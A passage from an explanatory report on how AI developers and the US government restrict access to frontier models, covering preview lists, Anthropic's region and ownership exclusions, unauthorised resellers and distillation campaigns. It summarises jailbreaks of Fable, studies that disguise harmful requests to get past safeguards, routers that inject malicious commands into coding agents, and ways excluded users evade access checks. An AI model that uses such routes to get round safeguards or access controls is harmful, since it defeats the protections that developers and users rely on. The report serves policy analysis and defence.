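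| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | About 20 approved partners | Which organisation held the account |

With an exclusion, the developer admits everyone by default and has to find each person who should be kept out, and those people have no reason to come forward. If Fable had 100 million foreign users and a check caught 99.9% of them, 100,000 would still get through. With a list, the developer blocks everyone by default and needs to identify only the customers it lets in. A customer left off by mistake will complain, and the developer can correct the error.

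A list is also much easier to apply through an intermediary. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Amazon's Bedrock was one of the routes to GPT-5.6. OpenAI could tell Amazon which accounts to enable, without Amazon having to investigate anyone. If the rule had excluded foreign nationals instead, Amazon would have faced the same questions about its customers' staff as it did with Fable.

The Mythos list became workable partly because the government stopped considering nationality within the approved organisations. Under the second letter, a foreign employee of a listed utility could use Mythos, but a foreign security company that Anthropic had already vetted for Glasswing still could not. The government now relied on the listed organisations to supervise their own people. The exemption that Axios quoted covers employees but does not mention contractors, who often do security work.

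As with Daybreak, someone at an approved company could still pass on an outsider's questions. OpenAI can at least follow up on suspicious traffic more easily with 20 customers than with millions, because it knows whom to contact. But the limit also means that almost every honest user has to wait.

In this case the wait was short. The government cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI released the models to the public two days later. In the weeks before, Altman had what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

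### The government's reasons and the experts' objections

In his first letter, Lutnick cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology which an adversary's military intelligence could use, but he did not explain why the restrictions on Anthropic were necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks claimed that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable.

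Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later defended the decision in Congress. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter beforehand, and said the law did not require them to.

Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated the exercise. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

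Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts came to a similar view. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not already pose. He organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they argued that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, and that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In their view, the order took good tools away from defenders and did little to hold back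 attackers, who could use other tools.

The published evidence on the Amazon report favours Anthropic and the experts, but it doesn't show that Fable was safe from more serious attacks. In a brief round of testing before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, a universal bypass could give the public much of what was meant only for Glasswing partners.

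A ban on foreign nationals would have been an odd remedy even for that danger, because an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign spy. Anthropic responded to the reported technique by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, whoever is asking. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

OpenAI accepted the customer-by-customer approvals but objected to them. It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad, and should not become the long-term default. It objected to the government having a say in who got access rather than to limited access as such, since it had already restricted its most permissive cyber models to users it had vetted. OpenAI said it had accepted the preview because this was the surest way to a general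 release within weeks.

An executive order of 2 June had set out a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so it was not simply reacting to the shutdown. But developers now have a strong reason to volunteer. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process.

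## Anthropic's exclusion of customers by region and owner

Anthropic's exclusions depend on where a user is, where her employer is based and who owns that employer. They predate the US government's rule on foreign nationals, which the government dropped within three weeks, and they remain in force.

### The rule since 12 November 2026

Anthropic supports only the countries and regions on its published list. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen among the countries missing from the list. Crimea and the Ukrainian regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia are also unsupported, according to Al-Manar's *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين* (2026).

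Anthropic doesn't allow anyone to use Claude while physically in an unsupported region, so an engineer at an eligible Paris company loses access on a business trip to Shanghai. It also excludes any organisation registered or headquartered in such a region, and any organisation elsewhere that is controlled or majority-owned by people or companies from there. Staff of an excluded organisation may not use Claude for its work, wherever they are.

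The rule covers Anthropic's own applications, its API, and Claude models that customers buy through cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind both the customer and the customer's users to the list of supported regions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to people who reach Claude through cloud providers, authorised resellers and other companies' products, and it forbids users to give anyone else access in breach of the regional rules. An application maker that serves an excluded company therefore also breaks the policy, even if it does not know who owns the company.

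### What changed and what Anthropic only clarified

Anthropic introduced the ownership rule in September 2025. Companies based in unsupported regions could not use its services before then, but some did so through subsidiaries registered in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route on paper. Anthropic announced the current version on 8 October 2026 and called it a clarification, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The 2025 announcement and the current rule compare as follows:

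| Who wants to use Claude | Announcement of September 2025 | Policy from 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person in an unsupported region | Already excluded | Excluded, even if her employer is eligible |
| A company based in an unsupported region | Already excluded | Excluded, with all its staff wherever they work |
| A company elsewhere whose majority owner is a company headquartered there | Newly excluded | Excluded |
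| A company elsewhere whose majority owners are individuals there | Not mentioned, but excluded if they control the company | Expressly excluded |
| A company elsewhere under control from there without a majority stake | Newly excluded by the general wording | Expressly excluded |

The current version is more explicit about individual owners and staff, but the general wording of 2025 already covered most of this. Some Russian media reported a new ban, an error that the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) corrected. Al-Manar, citing the Russian technology site Rozetked, says the version of 12 May 2026 already contained the same provisions. This account is third-hand, but it fits Anthropic's own description.

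Anthropic may still be enforcing the rule more strictly than before. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports that the company attributed the tightening to its upcoming stock market listing and its wish to remove customers who break the regional policy.

### How 48% of the shares can mean full control

Suppose that Straits Software, a company in Singapore, applies for a Claude account. Harbour Holdings, registered in another supported country, owns 60% of Straits. An investor in an unsupported region owns 80% of Harbour. People in supported countries hold all the other shares in both companies.

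Straits passes a check of the customer alone because it is registered and headquartered in Singapore, a supported country. It also passes a check of its direct owner, Harbour, which is in a supported country too. The investor appears only in a check of Harbour's shareholders, and whether Straits passes that check depends on how indirect ownership is counted.

One method multiplies the shares along the chain:

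0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

The investor has an indirect stake of 48% in Straits. If Straits paid a dollar in dividends and Harbour passed on everything it received, 48 cents would reach the investor. Straits is eligible by this measure because the stake is less than half.

The other method traces control. With 80% of Harbour's votes, the investor can choose its directors, who cast Harbour's 60% of the votes in Straits and so can choose Straits' directors too. Unless the companies' statutes or a shareholder agreement provide otherwise, the investor decides what Straits does and the owners of the other 52% cannot outvote her, so Straits is excluded under this method.

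Anthropic's wording supports the second method. The 2025 announcement prohibits organisations whose ownership subjects them to "control" from an unsupported region, which "includes" those "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. Majority ownership is thus only one case of control. Under the current rule, as EconoTimes summarises it, either a majority stake or control is enough to exclude an organisation. The word "indirectly" doesn't specify how to calculate a percentage held through several companies, but this doesn't matter for Straits because the investor controls it anyway.

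Multiplying the stakes at each level of ownership would also make the rule easy to evade. An owner who holds 60% at each of three levels has an indirect stake of 21.6% but still controls the company at the bottom. She could make that figure as small as she liked by adding holding companies.

The two tests can also differ in the other direction. If three unrelated investors in unsupported regions each owned 20% of Straits directly, they would hold 60% between them, but none would control it. EconoTimes' summary refers to people or organisations in those regions that "own a majority stake", which suggests that Anthropic would exclude Straits in this case too.

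Tracing control takes more work than reading one register because it requires records from every company in the ownership chain. A single country that keeps shareholders' names secret can stop the search. Both methods fail if a nominee holds shares for somebody else under a private agreement, because the records name the nominee instead of the real owner.

### Who could apply the test

If Straits signs a contract with Anthropic, Anthropic can ask for company records and refuse the account if they are missing. Many customers sign no such contract and instead buy Claude through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

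The cloud platform knows which entity pays the bill and could ask who owns it, but it can collect payment without knowing. It also loses its fee whenever it turns a customer away.

A reseller adds another company between Anthropic and the user. For example, a consultancy might buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock and supply it to Straits as part of a larger service. Amazon would see the consultancy, and Anthropic would see, at most, a customer of Amazon's. Only the consultancy would know that Straits was involved, and it would have little reason to look into Harbour's shareholders unless its own contract required it to.

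The rule formally applies to all three platforms. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported in 2025 that the rule covered customers of cloud services as well as direct customers, and Anthropic says it works with its partners to find and ban accounts that break it. However, neither Amazon nor Google appears to have published how it checks who owns Claude customers, if it checks at all. The available evidence on Microsoft suggests that its check was missing or did not work.

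### Ant, ByteDance and the Azure accounts

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that large Chinese companies were still using Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises three ways they reportedly gained access.

Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. Employees reached the accounts through an internal network connected to the Singapore business, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary of the *FT* report. The ownership rule was written for cases much like this, in which a parent company's staff use accounts held by a subsidiary abroad. Checking who owned the subsidiary should have been enough to refuse it the accounts.

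ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions instead of providing Claude itself. The engineers used these subscriptions through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Anthropic's customers were individuals, so it had no company whose owners it could look up. To apply its rule, Anthropic would have had to learn who employed each engineer and that the engineer was using a personal account for work.

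The third route ran through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft sold API access to the Singapore offices of Chinese companies, and engineers in mainland China then used Claude through their employers' internal networks, according to Point.md's *Anthropic борется с лазейками, позволяющими получить доступ к Claude в Китае*. A check of the billing address would have allowed these sales, because the address was in Singapore. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft knew who owned the buyers or had agreed with Anthropic to find out.

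The findings show that excluded companies got access by all three routes, but not how many people used them or for how long. They also rest on sources whom outsiders cannot question. In its reported reply, Anthropic restated its policy and said that its detection systems were continuous and evolving, but did not dispute the account.

Those systems look for indirect signs, such as the time zone set on a user's computer. Singapore and mainland China keep the same time, so the hour alone can't distinguish them. A computer may also record whether the user selected Shanghai or Singapore, but the user can change that setting in seconds. A time zone is also evidence only of location, not of who owns the user's employer. The rule excludes an Ant employee who really works in Singapore, but she would look like any other user there.

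Anthropic has reportedly also begun to require identity checks, including government IDs, for accounts it finds suspicious. An ID doesn't show who employs its holder or who owns the employer.

DT Next, citing the South Korean newspaper The Chosun, reports that brokers serving users in China have also obtained enterprise contracts with Anthropic or AWS through shell companies abroad, some in the United States.

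Anthropic's stock market filing gives some idea of how much business its enforcement missed or caught late. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that an estimated 5% to 7% of the company's revenue between January and September 2026 came from customers who broke any of its rules. The same share of its $11.6 billion in second-quarter sales would be about $580 million to $810 million.

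The estimate includes every kind of violation, and the filing doesn't identify the customers, so readers can't tell how much came from excluded regions or owners. The estimate also leaves out customers Anthropic has not yet detected. The company expanded its enforcement in August and September and expects the share to fall, but warns that some users may return through replacement accounts.

### The case for excluding by owner

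Anthropic's main argument is that governments can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, as Chinese law allows, and that companies find this pressure hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could use Claude to build software that ends up with the Chinese government or military. It could also use Claude's answers to train a competing model, which Anthropic has since accused several Chinese companies of doing.

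If this is right, asking about purpose would not help much, because a parent that can order its subsidiary to misuse a model can also order it to give a false purpose. OpenAI's Daybreak relies largely on what applicants say they will do. Others can check ownership, at least where company records are open, and a rule based on ownership also covers subsidiaries that a rule based on location would miss.

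Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons. It wrote that excluded companies could use its models to compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic is itself one of those companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had already called publicly for technological sanctions on China. However, an Anthropic executive put the revenue lost because of the rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*.

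### The objection from lawful users

The rule also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. A bookkeeper in Singapore who wants help with a spreadsheet cannot use Claude at work if her employer's majority owner is in Shanghai, even though she is in a supported country and her request is harmless. She has no say in who owns the company and may not know who does. Even the workarounds that the Financial Times described reportedly broke only Anthropic's terms, not US or Chinese law.

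Anthropic's argument allows for this, since it rests on what the owners could be forced to do, not on suspicion of the staff. But it is stronger for some uses than for others. A model that can find unknown software flaws would be valuable to a foreign military, while one that tidies spreadsheets adds little to what Chinese companies can get from their own models. Anthropic could apply the ownership test only to its most capable models and let the bookkeeper use an older one. However, that would do less to prevent copying, because answers from a weaker model can also be used to train other models.

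The rule is less clear for founders who have emigrated. A Russian passport alone does not exclude anyone, according to the-geek.ru, so a Russian in a supported country may use Claude at an independent local company. Sources differ on whether she may do so if she owns the company. 72news.ru describes the rule as covering owners who are citizens of unsupported states, while EconoTimes and Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) describe it as covering ownership by people or entities located there.

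On the first reading, a Russian who moved to Berlin and started a business would be excluded along with her German employees, while on the second they could all use Claude. The second reading fits Anthropic's reasons better because a government has less power over an owner who has left its territory, though it may still put pressure on her through relatives or property there.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked for international firms in China, told AFP in 2025 that no major US AI company had publicly imposed such a ban before. He expected the ban to have a modest immediate commercial effect and said other companies would face questions about whether to follow. In July 2026 Anthropic still described itself as the only leading developer that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad. Both the bookkeeper's employer and a subsidiary that works for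 the Chinese military can therefore probably buy a competitor's model.

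## Unauthorised resale of Claude and GPT access

People excluded by a developer's rules can often still use its models through an unauthorised reseller, a business that sells access without the developer's approval. Reports on China call these sellers "transfer stations". The buyer sends requests to the reseller's server, which forwards them to the model through accounts the reseller controls and returns the answers. The developer may have checked those accounts, but it has never dealt with the buyer.

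### Who sells and who buys

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a May 2026 article by Qian in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a market that operates openly on shopping sites, messaging apps and the code-sharing site GitHub. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, relied on desk research and informal conversations. She found that hardly anyone runs the whole supply chain. Some businesses supply accounts, others run the transfer stations, and smaller resellers buy access in bulk and repackage it for individuals.

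Buyers include professors, students, hobbyists and employees of technology companies. Some companies route internal work through a transfer station. Application makers also build resold access into their products, so their users may not know a reseller is involved.

The trade is technically illegal in China as well, because AI services there must register and pass a security assessment. According to Qian, most small sellers get away with not registering, but the risk grows with the size of the business. This may be one reason the market has so many small sellers.

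Resellers also operate outside China. *Free tokens for sale*, an August 2026 study by the log-in software company Okta, found more than half a dozen services advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms. Okta considers the English-language market much smaller than the Chinese one. It lists cost, access and a degree of anonymity as buyers' main reasons for using resellers.

An unauthorised reseller works much like a legitimate router, which can also spread traffic over a pool of its own accounts, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on router security. The two differ in their contracts and openness. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted a service as unofficial if it sold access in restricted regions using its own credentials and did not disclose where it sent requests. It excluded OpenRouter because OpenRouter discloses its routes.

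### Prices and number of users

Qian reports that transfer stations usually charge one yuan for tokens that cost a dollar at Anthropic's official prices. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly 14% of the official price. Poison Claude, a reseller in Okta's study, advertises prices at 5% to 15% of the official rate, depending on the model.

These are advertised prices, and a buyer's actual price per token matches them only if the seller counts tokens honestly and supplies the right model. Zhang and colleagues recorded the price lists of three unofficial services in December 2025 and found much smaller discounts. One service charged about seven times the official price for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two sets of prices are compatible, since Zhang and colleagues did not look at Claude and the services they studied were popular with academics.

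| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price of Claude at transfer stations | 10% to 30% of the official price | Qian, citing public discussions |
| Price at Poison Claude | 5% to 15% of the official price | The seller's own website |
| Price of GPT-5 at three services | 71%, 100% and 109% of the official price | Price lists recorded by Zhang and colleagues |
| Users of Poison Claude | 881 in total, 872 active | The service's own counter, read by Okta |
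| Research projects using an unofficial service | 21 of 92 | Code examined by Zhang and colleagues |

Qian describes three ways a reseller can make money at such low prices. It can sell access that cost it little or nothing, cheat buyers by supplying a cheaper model or using more tokens than necessary, or sell records of buyers' requests and the model's answers. Some Chinese developers told her that the records bring in the real profit. She could not verify that resellers systematically collect and sell them, although datasets of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate online.

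Okta found the user figures for Poison Claude on a status page that the operators had left open by mistake. That makes the figures better evidence than an advertisement, but nobody outside the service has checked them. The page doesn't define "active", and since it lists 99% of users as active, the term may only mean that the operators haven't closed the account. A similar page at another reseller, Ecomagent, showed fewer than 1,000 users.

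There is no reliable figure for the whole market. Zhang and colleagues searched the published code of papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 of which pointed to at least one unofficial service. By tracing the services' addresses to other projects on GitHub, they eventually found 17 services and 187 papers. The practice was common in one part of academic research, but the study provides little evidence about companies or hobbyists.

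Eleven of the 17 services ran on One API or programs derived from it, such as New API, which anyone can install. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of New API. This count is only a rough sign of interest in such software, because it includes repeat downloads and downloads by companies that run the program for their own staff.

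### How resale defeats a check

A reseller's account might be in the name of a designer in Toronto who has shown Anthropic her ID. If buyers in Moscow and Manchester send requests through it, Anthropic's records still show a verified person in a supported country, and Anthropic does not know the buyers' names or locations. A stricter ID check would make such an account harder to get, but it would still verify only the designer.

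If Anthropic bans a reseller's account, the reseller can move its buyers to another one, and the buyers may notice only a short interruption. Anthropic can't ban the buyers because it doesn't know who they are. If the reseller closes, its buyers can go to a competitor. Qian writes that sellers can set up a replacement within hours, though she gives no measurements. Zhang and colleagues found that four of their 17 services had shut down by the time they finished their paper, but did not know why.

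Bans force resellers to pay for replacement accounts, and Okta mentions sudden interruptions as a drawback for buyers. But resellers could hardly sell access at a tenth of the official price if accounts were expensive to replace, unless they made up the difference by cheating buyers or selling their data. These low prices therefore suggest that bans had not made ordinary accounts scarce by the summer of 2026.

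Resale also makes monitoring harder, because a reseller with a pool of accounts can spread one buyer's requests across several of them. The developer may then not find a suspicious account or be able to identify the buyer. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across accounts. Qian points out that Clio has caught networks of accounts sending similar spam requests, but considers it less suited to detecting a harmful project whose individual requests look innocent.

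Sometimes the account is with a cloud provider rather than the model's developer. Poison Claude says its pool includes accounts on Amazon's Bedrock, which would make Amazon responsible for checking the account holders. Ecomagent's website showed a sample answer with an identification code typical of Google's Vertex platform. Okta did not find such a code when it tested the service, so it is unclear whether Ecomagent still used Vertex. Okta reported the services to Anthropic, Amazon and Google, but the study doesn't report what those companies did.

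Okta recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up and replacing permanent API keys with credentials that expire quickly, to make fraudulent accounts more expensive. Okta sells products that do both, and it concedes that passkeys won't stop a determined human from opening an account. Short-lived credentials would limit the damage from a leaked key, but they would do less against a reseller that keeps the credentials on its own server, because its buyers never need to hold them.

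### Microsoft's lawsuit over resold Azure access

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the resale of access to its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The court unsealed the case in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. In February Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

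Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network with a similar division of labour to the one Qian later found in China. Some members developed tools to get around the safeguards, and others adapted and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. The network used the credentials of real Microsoft customers. Those customers may have passed every check Microsoft required, but the checks gave the company no information about the people who bought the access.

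Microsoft says the users produced sexual images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. It traced users to the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, among other countries, so many were probably not trying to get around a regional ban.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on. Microsoft said this disrupted the group and led some members to blame each other, including in e-mails to Microsoft's lawyers. It also said it was preparing criminal referrals and had identified two people in the United States whom it would not yet name. Microsoft reported no final judgment or conviction in this account.

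Microsoft achieved more than an account ban would have, because it took away infrastructure and exposed some of the organisers. But this required months of investigation and a court with jurisdiction over the website. A developer could hardly do the same for every reseller with a few hundred customers, especially if the operators lived in countries where a US judgment is hard to enforce. Microsoft also does not say what happened to most of the users.

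### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Zhang and colleagues tested three of their 17 services between September and December 2025, choosing them for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but not Claude, and compared them with the same models on the developers' own APIs, which gave them 24 pairs. They asked both models in each pair the same questions, with the same settings where possible, and ran each test three times.

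The questions came from a mathematics competition, a set of graduate-level science problems, a US medical licensing exam and a collection of legal tasks. The gap was largest on the medical questions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the unofficial services. The study's headline figure of 47.21% is the drop, in percentage points, from the official score to the worst of the three unofficial ones.

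Most gaps were smaller. On the mathematics and science questions, the best of the three services scored an average of 2.64 percentage points below the official APIs, and the worst scored 9.81 points below. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gave results consistent with the official API on 92% to 95% of the medical questions. A buyer could therefore use a service for weeks without noticing anything wrong, then get poor answers from another model or on a harder task.

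To find out which model was answering, the researchers used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap. It sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models, 60 of them in this study. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 45.83%, the closest match was not the advertised model. These failures were not all downgrades, as a count of the individual results shows:

| Closest match | Cases | Examples |
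|---|---|---|
| A cheaper, older or less capable model | 7 | GPT-4o mini matched the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B; DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its ordinary chat model |
| A newer or more capable model | 4 | GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5; Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| The advertised model, but with unusually different answers | 3 | GPT-5 mini at one service |
| The advertised model | 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro at all three services |

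A fingerprint doesn't prove which model a service runs. At two services, the supposed GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in the mathematics competition. Such a small model is unlikely to score that high, so the services may have used another model that was missing from the reference set.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on six services they had set up themselves, three that provided the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged services that provided the advertised model in 3% of trials. At that rate, 24 cases should produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 failures. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source, found a significant difference in 40 of 66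 comparisons.

The right model can also perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint at all three services, but its medical scores had fallen sharply. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They also found no link between price and accuracy. They could easily have missed one with only 24 cases, but a higher price does not guarantee accuracy.

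Reports about Claude are less systematic. Qian describes complaints that resellers secretly send requests for Opus to cheaper Claude models or to Chinese models, and notes that buyers usually have no reliable way to prove it.

### Whether the safeguards stay the same

The same study tested how the services responded to harmful requests. The researchers took 150 requests from two standard collections, disguised them with four known techniques for getting past safeguards, and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very harmful). They tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model.

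Some answers from the unofficial services were more harmful than those from the official APIs. With one technique, GPT-5 mini's harmfulness score was 0.05 at one service and 0.01 on OpenAI's API, both very low. Where the differences were larger, the official APIs gave the more harmful answers. With another technique, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's API and about 0.67 at the three services.

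These results show that a safety test on a developer's official API can't be relied on to predict what a reseller's customers will get. Likewise, a researcher who tests Gemini through a reseller may publish a result that doesn't apply to Google's own service. The results don't show that resellers generally remove safeguards. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean better safeguards, since a model that reasons poorly may give a less useful answer to a harmful question.

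### Tampering and theft

A reseller can also change an answer after the model has written it. This is particularly dangerous with coding agents, which run commands on the user's computer. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 services bought on shopping sites and 400 free ones from public online communities. They sent a coding agent's requests through each service and ran the commands that came back on an isolated computer to see what they did.

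Nine services, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. One of the free services did so only after handling 50 requests, and another only when an agent was working without human approval on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go. The researchers also planted login credentials for Amazon's cloud and a cryptocurrency wallet as bait. Seventeen free services led to the use of the credentials, and one emptied the wallet.

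That means about 2% of the services tampered with commands. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) explains that the researchers counted a service only if it replaced a command or a software package with one under an attacker's control. The true share in the sample could be higher, because a service may tamper only under conditions that the tests never met. One bad service among 28 is also too few to tell whether paid services are safer than free ones.

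The sample doesn't represent routers in general. Most of the services came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out those that serve large companies or accept customers only by invitation. A business that uses a well-known router under contract therefore can't assume its risk is 2%. The study also tested only for tampering and theft and didn't check whether each service had a developer's approval.

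In another experiment, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys where router operators would see it. Other people then used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. All of this traffic appeared to OpenAI to come from the researchers' account. The researchers could not always tell from the logs whether a reseller, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain had used the key.

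The researchers also set up poorly secured servers as decoys, and other services began to send their customers' requests through them. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the decoys handled about two billion tokens and 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, from 398 projects or computers. In 401 of these, the agent could run commands without asking the user first. The users had chosen one service and probably didn't know that their requests also went through a stranger's server. Each server along the way could read the full text, including any passwords.

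### What a buyer of a restricted model would get

The two resellers that Okta named advertised models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public. Neither advertised Mythos 5 or OpenAI's specialised cyber models. This suggests that the trade mainly undermines bans on individual users and rules about location and ownership. It doesn't show that resellers had access to the most restricted models.

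Those tiers are probably harder to resell. A banned reseller can replace an ordinary account cheaply, but replacing one that has access to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's most permissive cybersecurity tier, would require a new approval from the company. OpenAI also approves relatively few customers and can investigate them individually. But if a reseller obtained an approved key, the permission would apply to requests from any of its buyers, because OpenAI attaches the permission to the project behind the key.

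A buyer who saw such a model advertised couldn't be sure of getting it, because the reseller might supply a weaker model under the same name or forward the request from a project without the special permission. Either would accidentally keep a dangerous capability from the buyer, but this protection is limited, since the fingerprints in Zhang and colleagues' study pointed to the advertised model in 13 of 24 cases.

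Substitution also changes which safeguards apply. If the reseller forwards the request to the real Claude or GPT model, the model's refusal training still applies, but any warning or suspension goes to the reseller's account. If the reseller uses an open-weight model instead, Anthropic or OpenAI never sees the request and none of its safeguards apply. The buyer may then blame the company for a harmful answer that its model didn't write.

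### Cheap coding help and serious misuse

Most buyers may only want affordable help with programming. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that engineers and academics in China preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian's description of the buyers also suggests this, although neither she nor the studies of unofficial services measured what share of requests were for ordinary work.

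If so, the number of buyers is a poor measure of danger. Not all of Poison Claude's 881 users are potential attackers. A student who uses a reseller to fix a program does little harm beyond breaking Anthropic's terms, and she may suffer most herself if the reseller supplies a worse model or steals her passwords.

Even ordinary coding through resold access undermines Anthropic's rule on regions and owners. The rule is meant to stop excluded companies from using Claude to write better software, and records of their engineers' sessions are valuable for distillation. Someone who thinks the rule is too broad will see little harm in buying access for such work.

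Checks against serious misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, mainly concern the rare buyer who intends harm. A reseller gives that buyer the same anonymity as everyone else, and the many harmless requests make the dangerous ones harder to find. The Microsoft case shows that some people buy resold access to cause harm. But resale adds to the danger only if the buyer couldn't have got similar help elsewhere. Someone in a supported country can usually open an ordinary account or use an open-weight model. A reseller lets her use a stronger model without giving her name, and keep using it after the developer bans the account she was using.

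## Copying models through thousands of accounts

Some demand for resold access comes from AI companies that want to copy the models through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI object to competitors covertly distilling their models through thousands of accounts that look like separate customers.

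### The campaigns against Claude and GPT

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so its regional rule should have kept all three out.

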